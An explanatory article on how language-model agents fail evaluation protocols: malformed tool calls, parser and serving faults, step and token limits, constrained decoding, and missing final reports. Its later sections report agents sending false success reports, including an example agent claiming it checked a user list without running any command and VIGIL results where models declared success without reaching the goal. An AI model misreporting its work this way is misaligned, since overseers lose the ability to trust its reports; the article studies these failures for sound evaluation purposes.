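# Instruction-following failures in language-model agents that must use a fixed communication protocol

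## How an agent exchanges messages with its evaluator

A language-model agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools or commands, instead of giving a single reply. AI companies, universities and government institutes test agents on tasks like repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer, and they usually report the share of tasks an agent solves. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs the commands, shows the model the results, ends the attempt and marks the answer. The two can work together only if the model's messages follow a protocol, a set of fixed rules for the form, order and ending of messages. An agent that breaks these rules can fail a task it had solved. What an agent reports can also be false even if it follows every rule.

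In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the software into a scaffold (the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model) and an evaluation harness, which hosts the agent's working environment, tracks its calls and handles grading. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry in practice because many benchmarks come with their own scaffolds, so "harness" can also mean both parts together.

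### One episode, step by step

In an invented task, an agent has a command line on a Linux machine and must count the accounts that belong to people, excluding those for system services. It must finish with a line of the form "ANSWER: n". The correct count is 12. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the first prompt to the end of the exchange.

An episode opens with a system prompt that explains which tools exist, how to request them and how to finish. A user message then states the task. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, works this way. The default system prompt in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the guide to Inspect's standard agent, instructs the model to reason before acting and to report its answer through a special tool.

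Now the model writes its first message. In the agents that UK AISI ran on cybersecurity tasks, such a message had up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, which is a request to run something. In the example the harness expects tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the model sends this:

```
{"tool": "bash", "cmd": "awk -F: '$3 >= 1000 && $1 != \"nobody\"' /etc/passwd | wc -l"}
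```

The command counts the accounts in Linux's account file that have an ID number of 1000 or more, which on this machine belong to people. It excludes one service account, "nobody", by name because that account also has a high ID number.

Before anything runs on the machine, a parser, the part of the harness that turns text into an action, has to read the message. JSON uses double quotes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends, so the quotes around "nobody" each need a backslash in front of them. They have one here, so the parser accepts the message and the harness runs the command. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* stresses that the model only generates a structured request, while Inspect calls the function and returns the result. Inspect also returns some errors to the model, such as when a command runs too long or lacks permission to read a file, so the model can try something else. If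 the connection to the machine breaks, Inspect fails the episode with an error, because the model could do nothing about it.

Here the command works and prints 12. The harness adds this output, called the observation, to the conversation and calls the model again with the updated conversation. This cycle of message, parsing, action and observation repeats for as many rounds as the task needs, from a handful to thousands.

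Finally the model writes "ANSWER: 12". This terminal message, which the protocol requires to end the episode, goes to a grader. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare strings, a set of software tests, or another language model. Inspect has a grader for this kind of prompt, `answer()`, which UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes as extracting whatever follows "ANSWER:" and comparing it with the right answer. If the model had written "The machine has 12 user accounts", `answer()` would have marked it incorrect, with a note that the format was invalid, even though the number is right. Another Inspect grader, `includes()`, looks for the right answer anywhere in the output and would have accepted that sentence. It would also have accepted "The machine has 112 user accounts", which is wrong but contains "12".

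The log records the full exchange: prompts, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Kirgis and colleagues want it to include the grader's input, marking rules and decision too, because grading can also go wrong.

### Designs of the terminal message

A fixed line of text, as in the example, is the simplest design. Any model that writes text can produce it, and the short string is easy for the evaluator to check. However, the string doesn't show where the number came from. If the line is missing, the evaluator can't tell from its absence alone whether the model had no answer or put its answer in an ordinary sentence.

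In Inspect's standard agent, the model ends its work by calling a submit tool with its answer, so the log records exactly when the model signaled that it was finished. UK AISI adopted the tool partly because models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it. If only a submission can end the episode, the harness can treat such a message as an oversight and continue. The harness can also grade a submission, send the model a message that the answer was wrong, and let it try again, although Inspect allows only one attempt by default.

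According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the reference page for Inspect's agent functions, Inspect by default joins the submitted answer to any other text in the same message. A model that wrote "it is either 12 or 13" and submitted 13 would therefore pass an `includes()` check for 12. A stricter setting keeps only the submitted answer.

A third design requires the agent to make a specific report that the evaluator can check against the facts. Suppose the task were to create an account for a new colleague and then report whether the account exists. The evaluator could inspect the machine and the report separately, and so distinguish an agent that created the account but failed to report it from one that reported an account it had not created. *VIGIL*, the benchmark in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), applies this design to embodied agents, which perceive and act in a scene from a first-person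 view. It scores whether the scene reached the required state separately from whether the final report was correct. Across 20 models and 1,000 episodes, models that completed similar amounts of work differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in benchmark success, so much of the difference between them came from how they ended the episode. The paper acknowledges that requiring a report may reveal failures that a bare stop signal would hide, so the result may not carry over to other protocols.

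The last design has no special message, and the episode ends when the model stops calling tools. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents on its Claude models, describes a loop that runs until Claude responds without a tool call, and that response becomes the result. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives nearly the same rule but also requires the text to be of the type the developer asked for. This design suits products in which a person reads the reply and can write back. It suits an evaluator less well because a plan such as "Next I will check the user list" ends the episode just as an answer such as "There are 12" does. A question to the user or a statement that the task is impossible also ends it. Anthropic's kit labels a normal ending `success`, and that label can appear even when the count is wrong.

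### Limits, reminders and retries

An agent that never ends its episode could run indefinitely, so evaluators set limits. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on clock time, working time (which excludes waits, such as those for an overloaded model provider), messages, turns, tokens and money. A turn is one message generated by the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The guide's sample settings include 15 minutes, 30 messages, 300 turns and $2 per episode.

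A message limit in Inspect can allow fewer commands than it seems to, because it counts the whole conversation, including the prompts and the output of every command. With one command per message, a limit of 30 leaves room for the two opening messages, thirteen commands with their outputs, and an answer. A fourteenth command and its output would use up the limit before the model could answer.

An agent can reach its token limit sooner than the length of the conversation suggests. The model receives the whole conversation again at every step, and by default Inspect counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so a long message counts again at every later step. If each step adds about *k* tokens to the conversation, *n* steps use roughly *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens per step, the 512,000-token limit in Inspect's sample code runs out after about 31 steps,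 rather than the roughly 500 it would allow if each token counted once. Evaluators can partly avoid this by counting only the tokens the model writes.

Harnesses differ in what they do when an agent reaches the limit. Inspect stops the agent and grades whatever output exists. UK AISI notes that this output is "nearly always" marked incorrect. Anthropic's kit returns an error label and no result text. OpenAI's kit raises an error, but a developer can have it return a prepared sentence instead, and the episode's final output is then text the model did not write.

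Whether a limit distorts the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a benchmark for general cyberattack capability, where a budget that cuts the agent off early undermines the measurement. If the benchmark is meant to measure only one model in one scaffold on one budget, the cut-off is part of what it measures, and the doubt is instead whether the result is informative about real use.

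Harnesses also differ in how they handle a message that contains no tool call. With the submit tool switched on, Inspect inserts an automatic user message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and asks the model to submit if it believes it has finished. The evaluator can reword this reminder or supply code that decides each time whether the agent continues. With the submit tool switched off, Inspect by default ends the episode at once, so an agent that forgot to call a tool can't correct the mistake before it is graded. Each reminder uses up messages and tokens, and some of the models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests needed reminding often.

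Inspect can also retry a request a set number of times when a content filter blocks the model's reply. When a reply must follow a prescribed data format, Anthropic's kit stops retrying after a set number of invalid attempts. Evaluations usually treat infrastructure failures separately. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, marks episodes lost to such failures for a rerun instead of scoring them, but counts malformed output and exhausted budgets against the agent.

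### Four runs that score zero

An agent needs both task skill and instruction following to get "ANSWER: 12" to the grader. Task skill is the ability to solve the underlying problem, whatever form the answer must take. In the example, it means knowing where Linux lists its accounts, telling people's accounts from service accounts, and remembering the exception. Instruction following is doing what the prompt asks. Here, that mainly means obeying the protocol by writing valid JSON, using the right last line, and finishing before the limit.

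The line between them is not always clear. "Leave out the service accounts" is also an instruction, and an agent that counts every account may have misread the task or may not know how to tell the accounts apart. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly distinguishes task performance from operational validity, and argues that most benchmarks combine the two into one outcome. It also treats the difficulty of a harness as dependent on the model. A message format that one model follows easily may cause another to fail the episode.

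In four example runs of the user-count task, the limit is 30 messages and the harness stops at the first message it cannot parse.

In one case, the agent writes the correct command but omits the backslashes before the quotes around "nobody". The parser reads the first of those quotes as the end of the command, cannot parse the rest, and rejects the message. The harness then ends the episode with a score of zero, even though the log contains a working solution. OpenAI's kit also raises an error when a model sends malformed JSON.

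Another agent gets the backslashes right, and its first command returns 12. It then keeps checking, listing the home directories, looking through the login records, and counting again in a different way. It issues its fourteenth command without having written an answer. The episode ends at the limit, and the grader finds no "ANSWER:" line.

The third agent leaves out the exception for "nobody". Its shorter command contains no double quotes, so it parses without error. The machine prints 13, the agent writes "ANSWER: 13", and the grader marks it wrong, although the agent followed the protocol exactly. Because this agent knew less about Linux than the first, it wrote a command that was easier to format correctly.

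The fourth runs no command and sends only one message, "I checked the user list. ANSWER: 5". It also scores zero, but only because 5 is wrong. A guess of 12 would have received full marks, because the grader checks only the last line, not whether the agent counted the users.

All four runs appear as zero in a table of results, but a zero does not necessarily show that the model cannot do the task.

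## Messages the evaluator cannot read

In the user-count example, one agent had a working command but scored zero because it left out the backslashes. How often an agent loses credit for a correct decision this way depends on how the model writes, how much variation the parser accepts, and whether the software between them garbles messages that the model wrote correctly.

### How a parser finds an action

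The simplest parsers use string matching, which compares a message with a list of allowed strings. In a text game where "GO: north" is a legal move, such a parser would reject "go north". Some evaluators are less strict. For example, the benchmark used in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) strips punctuation and converts everything to lower case before it compares a tool call's values with the correct ones.

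A regular expression describes a set of strings, such as "ANSWER:" followed by any digits. It can find an answer in the middle of other text, but its designer has to decide which match counts. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much that choice matters. Verma had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once, then scored the saved responses with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave only 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working, which shows that a more permissive parser is not always more accurate.

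A message can be valid JSON and still break its JSON schema, which lists the fields the object must contain and the type of each. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026), adding instructions to the prompt led a model to label the function in its calls "function_name", but the scorer accepted only "name". The instructions turned 48 correct answers into wrong ones, but 35 of those became correct again once the scorer treated such labels as equivalent. By contrast, adding only an output template to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 300 items from 58.0% to 79.3%, although the template taught the model nothing about the tasks.

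Tool-call grammars are less visible to the evaluator. Developers train many models to write tool calls between special markers, in a format that varies by model family. The serving software, which runs the model and passes its output to the harness, needs a parser for that format. Without one, it treats the call as ordinary text.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *AGIBenchmark*. They ran a small Nemotron model through 72 episodes, and 64 ended because the harness received plain text instead of a tool call. In 60 of those, the text was a tool call written in an XML-like format that the serving program, Ollama, did not recognize. The model completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks, even in their simplest version. Zhu and colleagues conclude that its results mainly reflect how well the model's output matched what the parser could read. However, many of the unrecognized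 calls broke off after the function name or a single parameter, so a more tolerant parser might not have been able to use them all.

Changing the format can also remove failures. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved a set of database tasks from text-based actions to structured tool calls, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Judging by the logs, most of the gain probably came from fewer parsing failures. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, but the result shows that the action format can explain much of a low score.

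### Typical breakages

Many malformed messages are nearly correct. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (Huq and Madhyastha, 2026), a paper on training a small model to play dialogue games, lists typical near-misses: an added explanation, a missing prefix, wrong casing, stray punctuation, several actions at once, leaked role markers and a premature "DONE".

If a model writes an explanation before "GO: north", a parser that searches the message for a move can still read it, but a parser that expects only the move cannot. If the model sends several actions when the harness allows one per turn, the harness must either reject the message or run only part of it. If it runs only part, the model may continue as if it had carried out the whole plan.

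Role markers are the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's in the text the model reads. If the model writes one inside its reply, the marker can end up in the action and make it unreadable to the evaluator. The model may also continue past the marker and write the next user message or tool output itself.

A model normally ends its message with a stop token, which makes the serving software stop generating. If the model produces this token too early, the harness receives a message with a missing or incomplete action. If the software does not recognize the token, the model keeps writing past the end of its message. Huq and Madhyastha had to change their model's settings so that the software would stop at the end-of-message token used in chats as well as the end-of-text token.

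The token limit can cut off a reply before the action appears. Verma varied only this limit on the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with at most 8 new tokens per answer and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, and the limit cut off 59.2% of the replies. When Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode at 256 tokens, reasoning used up the whole limit, no answer followed, and accuracy was 8.4%. An agent cut off this way may have chosen the right tool in its reasoning, but the harness receives no call.

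One message can contain several faults. A user of the AI provider Groq posted a failed call by Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*. The marker that opens the tool-call section appears twice, followed by the Spanish word "función". The function's name begins "check_check", and an equals sign replaces the marker for the arguments. A person can still tell that the call was meant to check for a free consultation on Friday. Groq's interim remedy, described in the same thread, was to detect such calls and return an error so the user's software could retry.

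### How small error rates compound

An agent sends many messages, so even a low failure rate can end most long episodes. Let *e* be the probability that one attempt at a message fails, and let the harness allow *r* attempts per turn. A turn fails only if every attempt fails. If failures are independent, this happens with probability eʳ, and the agent survives *n* turns with probability

(1 − eʳ)ⁿ

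If an agent has one attempt per turn and each attempt fails 1% of the time, only 37% of episodes last 100 turns. With three attempts per turn, 45% last that long even at a failure rate of 20%, because the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.8%. At a failure rate of 5%, three attempts per turn let 99% of episodes last 100 turns. An agent with one attempt per turn would need a failure rate of about 0.01% to do as well.

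The Nemotron model in *AGIBenchmark* wrote 60 unreadable calls in 277 replies, or about 22%, and each one ended its episode. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 9% of episodes would get through ten replies without an unreadable call. The actual episodes averaged fewer than four replies.

The formula is only a rough guide because real errors are correlated. Suppose that in the 5% example one failure in ten has a cause that no retry can fix, such as a command whose quotation marks the model always gets wrong. About 0.5% of turns then fail however many attempts the harness allows, and survival over 100 turns drops from 99% to about 60%. Retries are especially weak at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token and so will usually repeat its mistake when given the same prompt. The harness can make a retry more likely to succeed by adding the parser's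 error message to the prompt.

Errors can also spread from earlier messages to later ones because models copy patterns in the conversation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on the open-source serving program vLLM, describes one case. Each Kimi K2 tool call should have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained older calls with identifiers like "search:0", the model sometimes wrote "search:2" instead. The parser required the dot, so it discarded an otherwise valid call.

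Correlation can also make survival higher than the formula predicts. If nine episodes in ten never produce an error and the tenth has an error rate of 10%, the average rate is still 1%, but 90% of episodes survive 100 turns instead of 37%. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how many episodes an evaluator will lose.

### Faults in the serving software

The missing dot was one of three faults the vLLM engineer found. On a standard set of requests, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The same model on vLLM produced 218 valid ones.

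The largest fault was in the chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. The template should have added a marker at the end to open the model's turn, but vLLM silently dropped the setting that adds it. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. To find the cause, the engineer built the full prompt outside vLLM and sent it directly to the same model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the cause had to be in how vLLM prepared the prompt.

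Another fault arose when an earlier message had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template pasted the code for that list into the prompt.

After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. The engineer traced the remaining failures to the model, which sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a component that blocks such calls, so its perfect record is due to both the model and the service.

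Moonshot AI published the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test for such differences. It sends 4,000 requests to each provider that runs the model and measures the share of tool calls that fit the required schema. It also measures how closely the provider's model matches the official service in when it calls a tool. This agreement score combines the share of the provider's calls that the official service also made with the share of official calls that the provider reproduced. Because the model's output is partly random, the official service scores only 84% on average when compared with itself, and Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80%. The table gives some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested on November 15, 2025.

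| Provider or software | Agreement on when to call | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

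At vLLM's rate of valid calls, only about 6% of ten-call episodes would finish without an invalid call if retries were not allowed. An evaluator who used one of the weaker providers could easily mistake the provider's errors for a weakness of the model. The share of valid calls is not a sufficient measure, because on Groq every call was valid but the model called tools less often than it should have. Agreement with the official service does not guarantee correctness either, since the official service can also make bad decisions.

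Some of these faults do not involve parsers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd benchmark scores came from users who ran the company's models with the wrong settings, including the temperature. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can also change what the model writes. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version, which scored almost the same on knowledge and mathematics but solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. The loss did not recur with another model. These tests measured task scores, not how many malformed tool calls quantization causes. Moonshot checks for quantization damage with long mathematical answers because short tests can miss it.

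Evaluators can separate some of these causes by keeping the raw output. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) sorts failures this way. If raw tool-call syntax appears in the reply, or the final answer appears among the reasoning, NVIDIA suspects its own software. It classifies other failures as model behavior or as cases that need inspection.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed messages instead of repairing them. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The software masks each token that the grammar forbids by setting its probability to zero, then scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. If *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens, each allowed token's probability becomes

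p(token) / Z

If a model assigns a probability of 60% to an opening brace and 40% to the word "Sure", a JSON grammar removes "Sure" and raises the brace's probability to 100%.

A grammar guarantees the form of a finished message but not its content. In the user-count task, it could force the agent to end with "ANSWER:" and a number, but it would accept 13 as readily as 12. It also would not reliably fix the missing backslashes. If the model wrote a plain quotation mark before "nobody", the grammar would treat it as the end of the command and force the model to close the JSON object. The message would then parse, and the harness would run an incomplete command.

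The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call the right function with the right arguments. Its fourth version also tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark. *Notation Matters* (2026) tried other notations on BFCL, but in multi-turn tasks it could change only the inputs, because the evaluator for those tasks accepts only Python-style calls.

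Verma used version 4 of BFCL to measure separately whether tool calls were valid and whether they were correct. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time even without constrained decoding, but only about 55% of the calls were correct, and adding the constraint changed neither figure. Constrained decoding raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%, so most of the calls it made readable were apparently wrong. In a separate test with requests that needed no tool, Mistral-7B called a tool more than half the time, and a schema check does not catch unnecessary calls.

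A constraint can replace a visible failure with a hidden one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, required OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, a format that encloses each field in named tags. Accuracy fell by 59 percentage points. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". An evaluator who counts only parsing errors would see an improvement.

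### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared models that answered freely with models that had to use formats such as JSON. They found that format restrictions lowered reasoning accuracy and that stricter ones lowered it more, which started a long dispute. The software company dottxt replied the same year that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in more than the constraint. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) later suggested that accuracy may fall because a structured tool call requires the model to understand the request, choose a tool, obey the format and write a response at the same time.

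Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three of the four closed models they tested lost almost no accuracy when only asked for a format.

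These figures understate the value of masking for an agent. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they also searched unparseable replies for the right answer. Masking raised the share of replies with a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. A strict harness would have rejected the 44.3% of unmasked replies with an invalid format, whatever they contained, a much larger loss than the 1.6 points lost to masking.

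On school mathematics, Verma found the opposite, that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy more than asking for it did. Asking for JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 3.4 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 25.3. For Qwen3-8B, asking raised accuracy by 4.2 points and enforcement then lowered it by 1.2. Verma's first run had suggested a very different result, with Qwen3-8B scoring 27.2% when it answered freely, because its reasoning mode was on and the token limit cut off its answers. A comparison of formats can easily measure the effect of length instead.

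Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses when it must use a set format depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. With JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. These two models each lost less than 10 points when asked for the same detailed content in ordinary prose, so the longer instructions explain only part of the loss. Fan attributes much of Haiku's loss to replies that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the token budget.

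Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 and found it unaffected. Its accuracy without a format was similar in both studies, so spare capacity alone does not explain why their results differ. Fan's JSON schema was long and required several fields of explanation and checking, which makes truncation more likely. The results seem to depend on the particular schema and budget as much as on the use of JSON.

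*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that masking cannot lower accuracy if the grammar permits the correct answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by the value of *Z* at that step. Since *Z* is never greater than 1, the probability of the whole answer can only rise or stay the same. The proof counts an answer that the parser cannot extract as wrong.

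An invented example shows why these conditions matter. A model starts 60% of its replies with JSON, and half of those answers are right. It starts the other 40% with a prose explanation, and 90% of those answers are right. With a strict parser that accepts only JSON, masking raises the model's score from 30% to 50%. With a grader that also accepts prose, masking lowers the score from 66% to 50%.

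Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models as problem solvers and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. Gains were more consistent when the constraint also gave information about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is unpredictable if the constraint also covers the reasoning. The large loss Verma found for Llama is compatible with the proof if enforcing the constraint changed how the model reasoned.

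Results are more consistent for a remedy, letting the model reason before it formats its answer. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but token use roughly doubled. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved 43 comparisons and worsened 11. In Fan's tests, reasoning before formatting recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

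A harness can prevent a model from reasoning visibly before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, the model sent the arguments without visible reasoning and scored 10%, compared with 60% when it could answer freely. When the call was optional, it scored 57% but made the call in only 8 of 100 replies. A harness that required a function call to submit the answer would have rejected most of the other 92.

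## Final messages that never come

In a no-report failure, an agent's budget runs out before it sends a terminal message. This can happen even when every message the agent sends is readable. In the user-count example, the agent had the correct number but kept checking it until it reached the message limit.

When a run reaches its limit without a final message, the agent may have finished the task long before or made no progress at all. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which sets out rules for finding failures in agents' logs, calls it a "termination miss" when an agent has produced its final answer but goes on reasoning or calling tools. In a "premature termination", the agent stops before it has met the conditions for finishing. A prompt that urges agents to finish could reduce termination misses but cause more premature terminations.

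### Household tasks with a mandatory report

*Done, But Not Sure* introduced VIGIL in May 2026, a household benchmark that measures how often agents finish a task without reporting it. An agent receives the task, one first-person image per step, and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by giving its position in the image, or report. The simulator never indicates whether an action worked.

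The 1,000 episodes fall into eight families of 125. Four families each test one ability: clicking on a named object, walking up to an object, finding an object that is out of view, or telling whether an object is open or closed, or on or off. The other four combine abilities, such as walking to a refrigerator and opening it, or clearing an obstacle first. The agent has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the family.

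To end an episode, the agent must send a report with a status, such as "success", "fail" or "closed", and a short justification. Fixed rules compare the status with the hidden state of the scene. Each episode then gets two scores:

- *W* is 1 if the scene meets the goal at the end of the episode, and 0 if not.
- *B* is 1 if *W* is 1, the agent's last action was a report, and the report matches the scene. Otherwise *B* is 0.

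If an agent switches on a lamp as asked and then wanders until its steps run out, *W* is 1 and *B* is 0. The average of *W* − *B* over all episodes is the share in which the agent reached the goal but got no credit. *W* does not measure task skill alone. In the open-or-closed family, the agent only needs to keep the object in view, and seven of the ten models that the paper studies most closely did so in more than 90% of episodes.

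Two models with almost the same *W* had very different *B*. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their *B* scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. Doubao lost credit for 33 of the 404 goals it reached, and InternVL for 225 of 399. InternVL sent no report in 201 of those episodes. Most of its actions after reaching a goal were navigation commands, so it kept moving around a scene that was already in the required state.

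InternVL did badly even at clicking on a named object, which takes one click and one report. It clicked on the right object in 99 of 125 episodes but got credit for only 20. The click does not change the scene, so the agent cannot see whether it hit the target. Yet under the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got credit for all 115 of its correct clicks.

When models reported correctly, they did so on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the scene first met the goal. Slow recognition therefore does not seem to be the usual problem, and more steps alone would probably not have produced many of the missing reports. However, these averages cover only episodes that ended correctly, and a five-step episode leaves no room for a long delay.

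### Silence and false reports

*B* is zero for both a false report and silence, so it favors a model that sends a report whether or not it has reached the goal. The table shows how often each of the ten models sent a report when it had reached the goal and when it had not. The last two columns come from an experiment with added feedback. Figures are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

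| Model | *W* | *B* | Reported, goal reached | Reported, goal not reached | Change in *W* with feedback | Change in *B* with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 99.3 | 57.4 | +13.9 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 84.6 | 32.6 | +8.0 | +12.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 95.8 | 61.1 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 89.3 | 42.8 | +11.3 | +12.1 |
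| Qwen3-VL-32B (thinking) | 30.7 | 26.4 | 93.2 | 55.0 | +4.0 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 98.6 | 85.7 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 81.0 | 29.8 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 94.0 | 91.7 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 57.7 | 42.1 | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 49.6 | 14.1 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

InternVL failed to report too often, but it was over three times as likely to report when it had reached the goal as when it had not, so its reports did depend on the scene. Claude Sonnet 4 reported in more than nine episodes out of ten whether or not it had reached the goal. Some reports sent without reaching the goal were accurate reports of failure, but Claude Sonnet 4 sent 650 false reports of success. The small gap between its *W* and *B* is not evidence of reliable reporting, because it reached few goals and so could lose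 few successes by failing to report.

Doubao may also lead InternVL partly because it reports more readily, since it reported in 61% of the episodes in which it had not reached the goal. Reports about what an object looks like can be false too. In one episode with a closed microwave, Gemini and GPT-5.4 reported that it was closed, while Doubao, given the same starting image, reported that it was open.

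In each of the ten models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had neither moved nearer to its target nor changed anything relevant. *Done, But Not Sure* suggests that the model may misjudge the scene or may use the report as a default way to stop. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The paper also rescored the saved episodes as if each had ended with a report of success. *B* rose from 17.4% to 29.1% for InternVL and from 18.9% to 28.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B without its thinking mode. The other eight models lost credit, because "success" is never the right status in the open-or-closed family. This rescoring measures how much finished work went unreported, but it gives no evidence that InternVL would have stopped at the right time.

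The prompt could have discouraged reports, because two of its lines warned agents not to claim success based on how things looked. The researchers removed both lines and reran 20 open-weight configurations. InternVL still ran out of steps without a report in 68.2% of episodes, compared with 66.1% before, so the warnings do not explain its missing reports. They may have lowered *B* for Qwen3-VL-32B, which changed the most, rising from 18.9% to 23.7% after the lines were removed.

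### What action feedback changed

Some reports might be missing because the agent kept bumping into furniture and ran out of steps. To test this, the researchers reran the ten models and told them after every action whether the object was too far away to touch and whether something blocked the path. They did not tell the models whether the agent had reached the goal.

Gemini, Doubao, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 gained 12 to 13 points in *B*. *W* rose about as much for Gemini, Doubao and Qwen3.5, so these models reached more goals and reported them as reliably as before. Qwen3.6 gained more in *B* than in *W*, and the share of its episodes that ran out of steps without a report fell by 17.6 points, so getting stuck does seem to have prevented some of its reports.

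The other six models gained at most 3 points in *B*. Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8, and its false reports fell by 23 points. But it also ran out of steps 8.5 points more often, and its *B* rose by only 0.9. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model tuned for robotics, reached the goal 3 points more often, but its *B* did not rise. InternVL met obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it ran out of steps without reporting just as often as before. Its *W* did not rise either, so the experiment hardly tests what InternVL would do if it moved around well. For the ten models as a group, the results support the paper's conclusion that getting stuck cannot explain all the missing and false reports.

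All these episodes took place in simulated houses, and the paper does not claim that the results hold for physical robots. Its main comparison also leaves out three models that could barely operate the interface or never got credit. One of them, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, reached the goal in 18.3% of episodes and had a *B* of zero.

Newer models may fail for reasons other than a missing final message. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated a simulated two-armed robot at a table and had a tool for declaring the task complete. Both models succeeded in only about a quarter of runs, but the step limit ended at most 4% of runs. In failed runs, the agents usually gave up or wrongly declared that they had finished, so missing final messages were clearly not their main problem. The tasks differ too much from VIGIL's to measure progress between the two generations.

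### Finished work that the agent does not recognize

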